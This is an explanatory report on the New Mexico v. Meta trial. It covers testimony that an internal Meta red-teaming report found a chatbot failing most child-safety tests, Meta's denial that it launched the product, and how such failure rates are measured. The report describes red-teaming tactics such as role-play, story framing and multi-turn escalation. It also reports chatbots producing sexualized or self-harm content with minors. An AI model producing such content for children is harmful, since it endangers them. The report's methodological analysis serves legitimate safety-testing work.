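# Meta's Statement That It Never Launched the Chatbot That Failed Its Child-Safety Tests

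## What was the New Mexico case about, and what is red teaming?

*State of New Mexico v. Meta Platforms* is a civil lawsuit about the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed it in December 2023 against Meta, which runs both platforms. A jury in Santa Fe heard the first part of the case in February and March 2026. In February the jurors learned that a Meta chatbot product had failed most of the company's internal child-safety tests. Meta replied that, because of those tests, it had never launched the product. The tests were a form of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce responses that its rules forbid.

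### The claims

Torrez's office built its case on an undercover investigation. *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (Poritz, 2026) reported that staff opened decoy accounts in the names of children aged 14 and younger, and that the state alleged these accounts received sexually explicit images and posts even when the staff using them had shown no interest in such material. Meta called the investigation "ethically compromised". Its spokesperson Andy Stone objected to the photographs of children on the decoy accounts, to delays in reporting abuse material and to the disposal of data from the investigators' devices, according to the Associated Press (2026).

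Torrez sued under the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's consumer protection law, so much of the dispute was about honesty. He alleged that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children while its own employees and outside experts were warning it that they were not. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing on the case from Torrez's New Mexico Department of Justice, also lists recommendation systems that steered children's accounts toward sexual material and predatory adults, weak age checks, and features that Meta built to hold users' attention.

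He also claimed public nuisance, which in New Mexico law is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. The term usually concerns shared goods such as clean air, according to the public radio station KANW (2026). The state sought a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation for unfair practices. It also sought abatement of the nuisance, meaning court-ordered steps to end it and its continuing harm.

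Section 230, a federal law, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, so the state's lawyers sued over how Meta itself designed its products and what it told people about them. Meta argued that Section 230 still protected it and tried several times to have the case dismissed. Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused the last request on 12 January 2026, three weeks before the trial, according to KANW's *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation*. Torrez had originally sued Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, too. Zuckerberg was no longer a defendant by the time of the trial, but he had given a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial), according to *Undercover investigation of Meta heads to trial in New Mexico*.

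Chatbots hardly figured in the case at the start. The summary of the complaint in Digital Policy Alert's *New Mexico Attorney General's Office filed consumer protection lawsuit against Meta Platforms* lists feeds, infinite scroll, push notifications, disappearing posts and autoplay video as the features Torrez objected to. It lists no chatbot. Meta had introduced its current assistant, Meta AI, only ten weeks before he filed.

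### Two phases, two questions

Biedscheid split the trial into two phases. In Phase 1, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury heard the Unfair Practices Act claim. In Phase 2, from 4 to 22 May, Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. He kept most of the evidence about statewide harm out of Phase 1 so that jurors would not confuse the two claims, as he explained in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The state won both phases.

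The jury had to decide whether Meta broke the law by giving an inaccurate account of its platforms and their risks, either in what it said or in what it left out. If the jurors found that it did, they also had to count the violations. Biedscheid told them to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a platform because they weren't properly informed of the alleged risks, or would not have used it had they known.

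Phase 2 dealt with harm to the community and what a court could order Meta to do about it. Meta's lawyers compared the case to one against a polluting factory. They argued that a judge may order the owner to stop the emissions and remedy the harm they have already done, but may not demolish the factory or make the owner pay for health problems that the emissions did not cause. Biedscheid accepted this limit on his powers and used the analogy to explain his ruling, with the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertising as its product, and the psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution.

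### The opening statements

Lawyers for both sides addressed the jury on 9 February. *New Mexico goes to trial to accuse Meta of facilitating child predators* (Feiner, 2026) describes how Don Migliori, for the state, contrasted slides of "what Meta said" with slides of "what Meta knew". For example, Meta's executives had said publicly that children under 13 were not allowed on the platforms, but Migliori cited an internal estimate that Instagram had 4 million accounts belonging to children under that age. He also showed a 2018 email in which Zuckerberg told senior colleagues that keeping people safe was "the counterbalance and not the main point."

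This way of arguing depends on internal documents, and the state had many of them. It had spent more than two years in litigation, which includes discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents. Torrez told reporters outside the courthouse that the most damaging information would come from inside Meta, according to KANW's *New Mexico case against Meta tied to child exploitation opens* (2026).

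Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, told the jury that the case was about whether Meta had told the truth, "not about whether there is bad content" on Facebook and Instagram. He said Meta had deceived nobody because it had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that some harmful material "does get past" its safeguards. He also pointed to the company's work removing child sexual abuse material and other forbidden content, and to the reports it publishes on how often it finds such content.

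This is a serious defense against a charge of deception, because a company that admits its safeguards let some harmful content through has not promised to block all of it. Its strength depends on how much people could learn from the warnings. A warning that some harmful content gets through would be true whether a teenager saw it once a year or every week, and a parent deciding whether to allow an account would want to know which.

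Huff was speaking about things that users post and Meta fails to catch, whereas a chatbot's answers come from Meta's own software. Meta's reply about the failed chatbot tests was also different, because it said the product was never released to the public. Assessing that reply requires knowing which product Meta meant, which is difficult because its names for its chatbots overlap.

### Meta AI, AI characters and AI Studio

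Meta AI is the company's general assistant, a chatbot that answers questions and makes images. Meta introduced it on 27 September 2023, as reported in Axios' *Meta debuts new AI assistant and chatbots* (2023). It began as a beta for users in the United States on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta later added it to Facebook and gave it its own app.

AI characters are chatbots with a persona. Meta released the first 28 on the same day as the assistant, also in beta, and hired celebrities such as Snoop Dogg to play some of them, according to Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023).

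AI Studio is Meta's tool for making such characters. In September 2023 it was still used mainly by Meta itself. Meta (2023) said it had made some of its first characters with the tool and that other people might one day be able to make their own. On 29 July 2024, the company began opening AI Studio to the American public. According to Meta (2024), anyone could now choose a character's name, personality, tone and picture, then keep it private, share it with friends, or let strangers find it and chat with it. Instagram creators could also make a version of themselves to answer messages from fans. In August 2026 Meta stopped people from making new characters but left the existing ones running.

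A user talks to an AI character, which somebody made in AI Studio. People confuse the two because AI Studio has also been the page where users look for characters, so a person can fairly describe the same conversation as being with an AI character or with AI Studio.

The age rules differed between the products and changed over time. Meta AI has a minimum age of 13, the same as Instagram and Facebook, though the online-safety organization Internet Matters notes that it has no strong age check. In August 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, found that teenagers could message the assistant or talk to versions of it that act as companions. The AI Studio page had a separate restriction. After *The Wall Street Journal* investigated chatbots that users had made there, 404 Media reporters tried to open the page from several Instagram accounts registered to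 minors and got an error message each time (*Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*).

In October 2025 the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, Mosseri and Wang (2025), wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that even with a block on that page, teenagers could still chat with a limited group of characters on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. On 23 January 2026, ten days before the trial began, Meta added a notice to the same post that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide over the coming weeks while it built a new version. Teenagers could still use the assistant, Meta AI. Meta's help page for parents has since described the same arrangement.

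### How red teaming works

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In software, the red team attacks its own side's product, usually before release, to find faults the company can then fix. For example, suppose a railway company builds a chatbot to answer passengers' questions and forbids it to promise refunds, because only staff can grant them.

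The testers begin by choosing a category from the company's content policy, which sets out what the chatbot may and may not say. Here the category is unauthorized promises. The testers need a rule precise enough to grade answers against. For example, they need to decide in advance whether "you will probably get your money back" counts as a promise, or two of them will grade the same answer differently.

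Next they write prompts meant to make the chatbot break the rule. A few are direct, such as "My train was late, promise me a refund." Others are indirect. A tester may pretend to be the station manager and order the chatbot to approve the claim, ask for a short story in which a conductor promises a passenger her money back, or chat about the weather for ten messages before asking for the refund. Some teams also use a second AI system to write thousands of prompts.

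The testers then give the prompts to the chatbot, record every answer and grade it. An answer that breaks the company's own content policy is called a violating response. People can grade the answers, or a program can grade them while people check a sample.

The arithmetic is simple. The failure rate is the share of test attempts in a category that the testers count as failures:

failure rate = failed attempts ÷ all attempts in the category

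If the railway's testers make 200 attempts and the chatbot promises a refund in 30 of them, the failure rate for unauthorized promises is 15 percent. Testers calculate a separate rate for each category, so if the chatbot gives out staff members' private telephone numbers in 4 of 50 attempts, the rate for that category is 8 percent. The 15 percent rate does not mean that 15 percent of ordinary passengers will get a false promise, because most passengers are not trying to extract one.

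Then the engineers try to repair the fault. They may rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions, train the underlying model on better answers, or add a filter that catches a promise before the passenger sees it. The testers run the old prompts again and write new ones, since a repair can teach a chatbot to resist only the exact wording of the first test. They should also check that it will still explain the refund policy to someone who asks, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss refunds at all would fail none of those prompts but be useless.

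Suppose the second round lowers the failure rate from 15 percent to 3. Someone still has to decide whether 3 percent is low enough, which depends on how much harm a failure does. A few mistaken refunds are a nuisance to a railway, but the same rate could be intolerable in a category concerning children's safety. Some companies settle this beforehand with a release gate, a rule that a product may not be released until it passes a stated test. Without such a rule, managers can release the product even if testers report a bad result.

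## What did the court hear, what did Meta answer, and who replied?

Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University and an expert witness for the state, told the jury about the chatbot tests on Monday, 16 February 2026, a week after opening statements. Meta responded publicly the same day, to the press and on X.

### McCoy's testimony

McCoy had already testified on the Thursday and Friday before. Judge Biedscheid admitted him as an expert in "social media integrity systems", according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court. "Integrity" is the industry's word for work against abuse and harmful content. On the Friday he discussed autoplay, endless scroll and "low value" notifications, and testified that people inside Meta considered these features "dark patterns and addictive-like designs". (A dark pattern is a design that steers people into doing something they might not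 otherwise choose.)

His chatbot testimony also relied on Meta's own material. As an expert witness he had access to the documents that Meta had handed over in discovery, and he told the jurors about tests that Meta had run. The results came from the June 2025 report, an internal red-teaming report dated 6 June 2025. It covered three categories, and Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* gave the failure rate for each:

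| Category | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

In the worst category the chatbot failed about two attempts in three. Even in the best one it failed more often than it passed.

McCoy said that, given the severity of some of the conversation types, he would not want "an under-18 user to be exposed to" them. He also said that red teaming "should definitely" take place before Meta's products reach the public, especially if minors will use them. Both opinions are consistent with Meta's answer that it tested the product, saw the problem and never launched it.

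McCoy also said the document showed results for the product "when it was deployed", the financial news site Benzinga reported. This conflicts with Meta's statement that it never launched the chatbot.

McCoy also made a wider accusation that day. He said internal documents showed that Meta had released chatbot features and Reels, its short-video feature, without proper testing, according to *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026). MLex, a news service that covers regulation, published the story just before 6 p.m. Santa Fe time. Releasing a product without proper testing is a different fault from building one that fails its tests. Both could apply to the same chatbot if Meta released it first and tested it thoroughly afterward, which would fit McCoy's remark about deployment. Or he may have been talking about more than one product.

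McCoy was already a published critic of Instagram when he testified, having written a study of the platform with Laura Edelson, a fellow researcher, and Arturo Béjar, a former senior engineering director at Meta who also testified in the case. Béjar is a fellow of the research center that McCoy co-founded, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). These ties matter little for the three percentages, which are Meta's own, but more for McCoy's interpretation of the documents, including whether the product in the June 2025 report had reached the public.

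Axios saw the results through Courtroom View Network, a service that films trials. The network recorded the proceedings in full, according to its page *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026), but it covers only what happens on the record in front of the jury. Its video can therefore show what McCoy said. It would not include any argument the lawyers had about the June 2025 report while the jurors were out of the room.

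### Meta's answer

Meta had not answered Axios's request for comment when Axios first published its story. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone later wrote on X that "after our red teaming efforts revealed concerns, we did not launch this product." He added, "That's the very reason we test products in the first place."

Meta also sent Axios a statement saying that red-teaming testers set out to provoke violating responses, and that the results therefore do not show what users experience.

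Between them, the post and the statement make four claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Someone with access to Meta's records could check Stone's claim that Meta did not launch the product, but they would first need to know which product he meant, and he didn't name it. "This product" could be an entirely new chatbot, a new version of an existing one, or an underlying model that Meta was considering for several chatbots. If Meta tested a new model for its AI characters, disliked the results and dropped it, Stone's statement would be true, but teenagers would have gone on talking to the old characters, and the June 2025 report might contain no information about those.

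In his first sentence, Stone places the tests before the decision not to launch, and in his second he implies that they caused it. That may well be right, but companies also abandon products because they cost too much, work badly or no longer fit the plan, and a poor safety result can be one consideration among several. The best evidence would be a record from the time showing that whoever made the decision cited the test results. Benzinga went further than Stone, reporting that Meta "halted the release" of a chatbot. That wording suggests a release was already planned or under way, whereas Stone said only that Meta did not launch the chatbot.

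*Red teaming is meant to provoke violations.* This is true of red teaming in general, and it would be true of these tests whether or not Meta released the product. It is a reason to interpret the percentages carefully, but not to think they are wrong, and Meta does not dispute them in any of its four claims.

The strength of Meta's claim that the results do not show what users experience depends on whether the product was launched. If it wasn't, the claim is correct, because no member of the public used the product. If it was, Meta would have to rely on the difference between testers' prompts and teenagers' prompts. That difference affects how often teenagers would have received such answers, but some could still have received them.

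Meta can consistently treat the results as serious enough to stop a launch and as a poor guide to real use, though a skeptic might see a contradiction. For a category such as child sexual exploitation, knowing that testers can get unsafe answers from a chatbot could be reason enough not to release it, however rarely ordinary users would get them.

Stone wrote that Meta held back one product after testing it, but he did not address McCoy's wider accusation that Meta released others without testing them properly. He made the statement on social media, where he was not under oath and the state's lawyers could not question him. Neither Axios' first story nor Benzinga's article mentions Meta's lawyers making the same argument to the jury that day.

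### How Axios changed its report

Axios's first version had a present-tense headline about Meta's "AI chatbots" in general. The opening sentence was just as broad: Axios wrote that Meta's chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation "nearly 70% of the time". Axios referred to a single "product" only when it turned to the figures.

The figures also became less precise. "Nearly 70%" is a generous rounding of 66.8 percent. Axios also reported McCoy's testimony that the chatbots broke Meta's content policies "almost two thirds of the time", apparently across all the tests. The simple average of the three rates is 61.7 percent, but the actual combined rate depends on how many attempts the testers made in each category, which Axios did not report.

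Axios then added as background that Meta had released AI Studio to the broader public in July 2024 and had paused teenagers' access to its AI characters the month before the testimony. Both facts were correct, but placing them so near the test results encouraged readers to assume that Meta had tested AI Studio or the characters made with it, which Axios had not reported. Benzinga made that connection explicitly, writing that the dispute "centers in part on" AI Studio.

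Axios later added Meta's statement and changed the headline to *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). This was a clear improvement in one respect, because the June 2025 results no longer appeared to describe every Meta chatbot. But McCoy and Meta disagreed about whether the product was unreleased, and the new headline presented Meta's side as fact. Adding "Meta says" would have been more accurate. The word "unreleased" seems to have come from Meta's statement, so readers shouldn't count Axios as an independent source for it. The rest of the headline is also awkward because, if the product was unreleased, it had no children to protect, and the tests could only find that it would have protected them badly.

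The first version stayed in circulation. An Axios newsletter listed the story as "Meta largely fails to protect kids from its own chatbots". *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice from NYU's Tandon engineering school, kept the original headline. Its summary gave the rate of policy violations as "up to 67%" and left out Meta's answer. A forum user reposted the original text on the day of the testimony. People who found the story in these places would not have learned that Meta denied releasing the product. The revised headline did not mention that anyone disputed this denial.

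### The public replies

The attorney general's office, child-safety groups and McCoy are not known to have replied directly to Meta's statement. Several of them have commented on Meta and chatbots at other times, and those comments are easy to mistake for replies.

The attorney general's office had answered Stone once before, in response to an earlier thread of his on X. Feiner reported that response on 10 February, six days before the chatbot testimony.

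Torrez spoke about chatbots on 22 April, about a month after the jury's verdict, in an interview for the website Tech Policy Press, *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case* (Hendrix, 2026). He had been describing the changes he wanted the judge to order, including real age verification, fewer notifications at night and during school, an end to encrypted messaging for minors, and an independent monitor. None concerned chatbots, and Hendrix asked whether the state wanted changes to those too. Torrez answered that the trial had included some "very limited" evidence and testimony about chatbots, which was "a little bit tangential". He then turned to his office's investigations of artificial intelligence companies and his worries about companion chatbots marketed to children. He did not discuss the June 2025 report or say whether Meta had released the product.

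His office's later publications don't take up the question either. The New Mexico Department of Justice's August 2026 briefing on the whole case does not mention chatbots. On 17 August, Fortune (2026) reported that Torrez was working with state lawmakers on two bills about consumer protection and children's online safety, and that the legislation would cover chatbots, but those plans concern companies' future conduct.

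The state's lawyers apparently did not contradict Stone in public, which is slight evidence in Meta's favor. They had the documents from discovery, so they were in a good position to contradict Stone if those documents plainly showed a launch. The evidence is only slight because lawyers in the middle of a trial have good reasons to save their arguments for the courtroom, and because Torrez regarded the chatbot evidence as marginal.

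The criticism from child-safety groups came half a year before Stone's post and concerned Meta's conduct with chatbots in general. In August 2025 Shelby Knox of the campaign group ParentsTogether Action responded to a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which had permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Knox said this was "not an oversight" and called it a system designed to make inappropriate interactions with minors seem normal, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. That month Common Sense Media also rated the companion versions of Meta AI unsafe for anyone under 18. These criticisms might make a reader less willing to trust Meta on this subject, but they can't establish what Meta did with the product in the June 2025 report.

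McCoy's colleagues could have responded in July 2026, when the NYU Center for Cybersecurity published its article about his part in the case. They wrote about the state's undercover account, the Instagram study and a newer audit of safety tools on four social media platforms, but did not mention the chatbot tests or Meta's answer.

Among news outlets, Benzinga came closest to testing Stone's claim. It printed his post and, directly beneath it, McCoy's remark that the product had been deployed, but it did not say which of them was right.

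## Was the tested product ever released?

McCoy told the jury that the test document showed "outcomes of the product when it was deployed." Stone said that Meta "did not launch this product." If they were referring to the same product, and meant the same thing by "deployed" and "launch," one of them was wrong, but public information does not show which.

Only a fragment of McCoy's remark has circulated. Benzinga quoted those eight words in *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot*, without the question McCoy was answering or the surrounding sentences. Benzinga also took the test figures from Axios, so its story may not be based on hearing the testimony firsthand.

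Press coverage connected the dispute with AI Studio. If McCoy meant that product, the dates are hard to reconcile with Meta's statement. AI Studio had been open to the American public for a little over ten months by the date on the June 2025 report, so the report can hardly describe tests from before the first release unless someone wrote up old results very late. But companies often work on new versions of products they have already released, and the developers of a new version might well call it AI Studio too.

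### What "deployed" and "launch" can mean

Deploying software means installing it on the computers where it will run. It may then be available to everyone, a small share of users in a trial, the company's own staff, or only the testers. "Launch" usually means making something available to the public. A company can therefore deploy a chatbot without launching it, and if Meta did that here, McCoy and Stone were both right.

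Testers also distinguish a bare model from the finished product, which includes its filters and standing instructions. An expert might tell a jury that the results came from the product "as deployed", meaning the complete system. But McCoy said "when" rather than "as", and most jurors would probably have understood him to mean that people were using the product.

"Outcomes" is an odd word for red-teaming results and would better suit a record of real conversations. If the document contained both, McCoy may have been describing a different page from the one with the failure rates. A few more lines of the transcript would probably clear this up.

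### A separate product that Meta shelved

Stone's post seems to be about a chatbot separate from the ones already in Meta's apps. On this reading, Meta built and tested the chatbot, disliked the results and dropped it. That would also explain why the product has no public name, since companies seldom announce products they abandon.

Meta's statement contradicts McCoy's remark, unless he meant a trial inside the company. He could have mistaken a prerelease test for a test of a live product, especially if Meta used similar names for both. That would be an embarrassing mistake for a witness who was under oath and had access to the documents, but it is plausible because the state had so much material, including an exhibit numbered 7976.

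It is harder to explain why the state would have wanted jurors to see the report. Jurors were counting violations by the number of misinformed minors on Meta's platforms, and no minor in New Mexico used a chatbot that Meta never released.

The state could still have offered the report to show what Meta knew. After seeing its own chatbot fail these tests in June 2025, Meta could no longer claim not to know what such software might tell a child. This use of the document would be legitimate but indirect, which would fit Torrez's later description of the chatbot evidence as "a little bit tangential".

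If Meta did shelve a separate product, teenagers never used it, except perhaps in a small trial. The failure rates would then not directly measure how Meta AI or the AI characters behave, and those products might have done better or worse on the same tests.

### A new version, tested while an older one was live

Meta may instead have been testing a replacement for something people already used, as software companies routinely do. This could have been a new model for its AI characters, a revised AI Studio or a configuration for teenagers. Communicate's *Meta halts AI chatbot interactions for teens amid child safety scrutiny* reports that Meta was developing new AI characters in January 2026 while adults kept using the existing ones. But that was more than seven months after the June 2025 report, so it doesn't show which product was tested.

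If this account is right, Stone could truthfully say that Meta did not launch the version it tested. McCoy read about AI Studio in a document written while it was public, so he could easily have described it as deployed. The accusation Hughes reported, that Meta released chatbot features without proper testing, could refer to the older version. Neither Stone nor McCoy would have said anything false on purpose, though each would have left out part of what happened.

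Teenagers' exposure would then depend on how much the rejected chatbot had in common with the live one. If both used the same model and filters, and Meta had changed only the menus or the selection of characters, the failure rates would apply almost as well to the live one. If Meta had replaced the model, the live chatbot could have been much safer or much less safe.

If Meta held back the new version because of the test results but left the old one running, the old one may have done better on comparable tests. But perhaps nobody had run those tests on the old version, or Meta applied a stricter standard to new releases than to products already in use. In either of those cases, a chatbot as dangerous as the one Meta held back could already have been available to the public, and Stone's post would still be accurate.

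A configuration for teenagers would presumably have had stricter safeguards than the ordinary one, so if it failed these tests, the ordinary one might well have failed them too. Some teenagers would have been using the ordinary one. Communicate reported that Meta identifies teenagers' accounts by the birthdate they enter and by software that predicts age. A 15-year-old who entered an adult's birthdate, and whom the software missed, would get the same chatbot as adults.

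### AI Studio as people were using it

The most damaging possibility for Meta is that its testers red-teamed the same version of the AI Studio chatbots that the public was using at the time. Companies red-team live products because users find new ways around the rules and each update can introduce new faults, so a report written ten months after release would not be unusual.

McCoy's remark about deployment would then be correct if taken literally. His opinion that red teaming "should definitely" come before release would also make more sense as testimony for the state, because a lawyer suing Meta has little reason to ask an expert to say that Meta did things in the right order. McCoy may therefore have believed that Meta tested too late. That is evidence of what he thought, but he could still have misread the document.

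This account directly contradicts Stone, because Meta had launched AI Studio in any ordinary sense of the word. If the account is right, Stone made a false statement. Doing so deliberately would have been reckless in the middle of a trial, against opponents who held Meta's documents. An honest mistake is easier to believe, because he was responding on the same day to a news story that referred loosely to Meta's "AI chatbots", and he may have had a different test in mind. But Meta has apparently not corrected the statement.

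Teenagers could have been exposed to the tested chatbots for a long time, since Meta did not announce its pause on AI characters for them until more than seven months after the report. The number who could use the chatbots during that time would depend on the age restrictions, which changed.

Internal documents filed in the New Mexico case indicate that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companion chatbots that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. The documents became public in January 2026, before McCoy testified. They make it difficult to argue that Meta kept minors away from risky chatbots altogether, but they do not establish that those companions were the chatbots tested in June 2025.

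### Which account fits best

It is hard to tell from the failure rates whether the tested product was ever released. Either an unfinished model without its filters or a finished product under attack from skilled testers could fail in two out of three attempts.

The most plausible account, though not by a wide margin, is that Meta tested a new version while another was live. Software companies often do this, and it requires neither a false statement from Stone nor a serious misreading by McCoy. But it is risky to prefer the account because it makes everyone right, since that is appealing whether or not it is true, and witnesses and company spokespeople are sometimes wrong.

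The tested product seems least likely to have been the public version of AI Studio, because the state could then easily have exposed Stone's error. A shelved product is harder to distinguish from a rejected new version. A company that builds new characters on a new model could describe the project either way, and would have an obvious reason to call it a separate product once the results were bad.

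### What the court record adds

Throughout his judgment of 6 August 2026, Biedscheid cites the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's transcript by page number. His last citation from Friday 13 February is to page 2,877, and his first from Tuesday 17 February is to page 3,550. McCoy's chatbot testimony on Monday 16 February should therefore be in the roughly 670 pages between them.

Biedscheid cites none of those pages, though he relies on McCoy's testimony from the previous week. He cites a different witness, Brian Levine, on chatbots. Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified in May about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualized interactions. Biedscheid identifies many internal Meta documents by exhibit number, but the June 2025 report is not among them. He never mentions AI Studio or says whether Meta released the product it tested.

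Cross-examination was the natural time to resolve the conflict, since Meta's lawyers could have asked McCoy how he knew that the product was deployed, or shown him a document recording the decision not to launch it. No known news report describes a cross-examination on this point. If it happened in front of the jury, Courtroom View Network, whose listing for 16 February includes a morning session with the state's witnesses, should have it on video.

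The June 2025 report and its exhibit number are not public, and McCoy's full answer has not been published. Neither Meta nor the state is known to have named the product in any later statement.

### The records that would decide it

The most useful page would be the one describing the scope of the tests. Such a report would normally identify the product and model version. It should also say whether the testers used the public app or an internal build, whether their accounts belonged to adults or teenagers, and which filters were on. If the page identified the product as the public version of AI Studio, Stone's statement would be wrong. A code name would be less conclusive, because companies use code names for both new products and updates to old ones.

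The record of the launch decision would show whether Meta stopped because of the test results. That reason might appear in the risk assessment that companies carry out before a release. Human reviewers have traditionally assessed legal, ethical, privacy and cybersecurity risks, according to *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, in which the American privacy nonprofit EPIC criticizes Meta's move toward using AI for this work. Emails and messages could also show the reason. The state obtained internal records about Zuckerberg's approval of companion chatbots for minors, so it may also have records about the product in the June 2025 report.

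Investigators would also need the version history of Meta's chatbots, showing which model, instructions and filters each one used on each date, for adults and for teenagers. The history would show whether Meta later put the tested model into another chatbot under a different name, and whether it fixed the faults first. It would also show which chatbot teenagers could use on 6 June 2025. If that chatbot ran on the same model and filters as the one in the report, Meta's decision not to launch "this product" would have done little to protect them.

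## What do the failure rates measure?

Meta told Axios that red-teaming results do not show what users experience. This claim is about red teaming in general, so readers can assess it without knowing which product Meta tested.

The June 2025 report's 66.8 percent failure rate for child sexual exploitation is the number of violating responses divided by the number of test attempts. It doesn't include any teenagers' conversations, and other testers could have gotten a different percentage from the same chatbot.

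In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research treat a measured rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability has no definite value until the testers specify what counts as a violation, what range of requests they are sampling from, and under what conditions they make their attempts. They found that published studies often define the rate ambiguously.

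### What can raise or lower the rate

The choice of prompts has a large effect on the failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied new voice models, gives results for two sets of difficult self-harm prompts. One set came from real users' recordings, and OpenAI wrote the other from its own safety policies. The company's older voice model failed 11 percent of the first set and 28 percent of the second.

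Badly chosen prompts can also make a chatbot seem worse than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test. Only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a chatbot could be marked down for answering a reasonable question.

Testers may try each prompt once, or try it many times and record a failure if any answer breaks the rules. If a chatbot fails a prompt with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure in *k* tries is:

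1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A prompt that works only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published study had given one testing method that many tries per prompt and a rival method only one, then declared the first more effective.

The meaning of Meta's 66.8 percent failure rate could depend on how many times the testers tried each prompt. If they tried each prompt once, the chatbot failed about two tries in three. If they tried each prompt ten times and counted any violation as a failure, the same rate would mean that the chatbot failed about one try in ten, assuming all the prompts were equally hard.

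Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) simulated children aged 7 to 11 talking to chatbots and found that answer quality fell by as much as 0.959 points on a five-point scale during longer exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that some problems may emerge only over a long exchange. Testers also have to decide whether to count replies or conversations. If one of the twenty replies in each conversation breaks the rules, the failure rate is 5 percent of replies but 100 percent of conversations.

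The choice of grader can also change the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeatedly put forbidden requests to a model. Their measured success rate was 100 percent when a program looked only for the wording of a refusal, 50 percent when an AI grader evaluated the content of the answers, and 42 percent when people checked informally.

Even a fairly accurate grader can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected result as:

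measured rate = (share of real violations caught × true rate) + (share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If two chatbots both fail half the time, a grader that grades 80 percent of each one's answers correctly can still report failure rates of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes with each. If Meta's grader caught 95 percent of real violations but also flagged 30 percent of acceptable answers, the measured rate of 66.8 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 57 percent.

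The company's policy determines which answers the grader counts as failures, so the same chatbot would fail more often under a strict policy than under a lax one. If Meta's testers graded by the chatbot rules that Reuters later reported, which allowed romantic conversations with children, the 66.8 percent failure rate would understate how often the chatbot said something most parents would object to. If they used a much stricter policy, some of the failures might have been fairly mild.

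Test results also depend on the user's apparent age. Arif and colleagues asked chatbots the same kinds of questions with no sign of who was asking, with hints that it was a child, and with the child's age stated. The hints raised safety scores by 8.6 to 46.8 percent, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9 to 30.4 percent. A test through an adult's account could exaggerate the danger to a teenager whose account gives the right age, though it might be fair for one who lied about their age.

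Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly*, published in September 2023, describes algorithms that filter out harmful responses before users see them. If the testers in 2025 switched such filters off, their failure rates would include some answers that no user could have received.

### What the public knows about the June 2025 tests

Very little of this information is available for the June 2025 report.

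| What affects the rate | What is public |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Testers meant them to provoke violations, according to Meta; the wording is unknown |
| Number of attempts | Unknown |
| Single or repeated attempts | Unknown |
| Conversation length | Unknown |
| Grader | Unknown |
| Policy | Meta's own content policies, according to McCoy; the version is unknown |
| Account's stated age | Unknown |
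| Filters on or off | Unknown |

If the testers marked each attempt as a pass or failure, they must have made at least 184 in the child sexual exploitation category, because no smaller number gives a failure rate that rounds to 66.8 percent. With 184 independent attempts, the margin of error from chance would be about seven percentage points either way. So chance in a small sample probably doesn't explain the high rate, and the main uncertainty is how Meta designed the tests.

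Meta's earlier descriptions of its red teaming help only a little in understanding the 2025 tests. In a 2023 document for the British government, Meta wrote that people testing its Llama 2 model had covered many kinds of risk and used extended dialogues, among other methods. The testers in 2025 may have worked similarly, but they were testing a later product and could have had different aims.

Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) explains that the law limits what child-safety testers can generate or possess, so they may use lawful substitutes for the worst material. "Child sexual exploitation" in Meta's report could therefore cover a wide range of answers, some much less serious than the name suggests. The public hasn't seen the prompts or the answers, so nobody outside the case can tell how serious a typical failure was.

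### How different ordinary use can be

Meta is right that a red-teaming rate is a poor estimate of how often users get bad answers. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which has measured both rates for the same model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on prompts the company chose because earlier models had handled them badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three new models, broke the rules on sexual content in 5.2 percent of these cases. When OpenAI had the model write new replies in a broadly representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, the estimated rate was 0.07 percent. Both figures are for the model without its additional filters, so most of the roughly 75-fold difference probably comes from the prompts.

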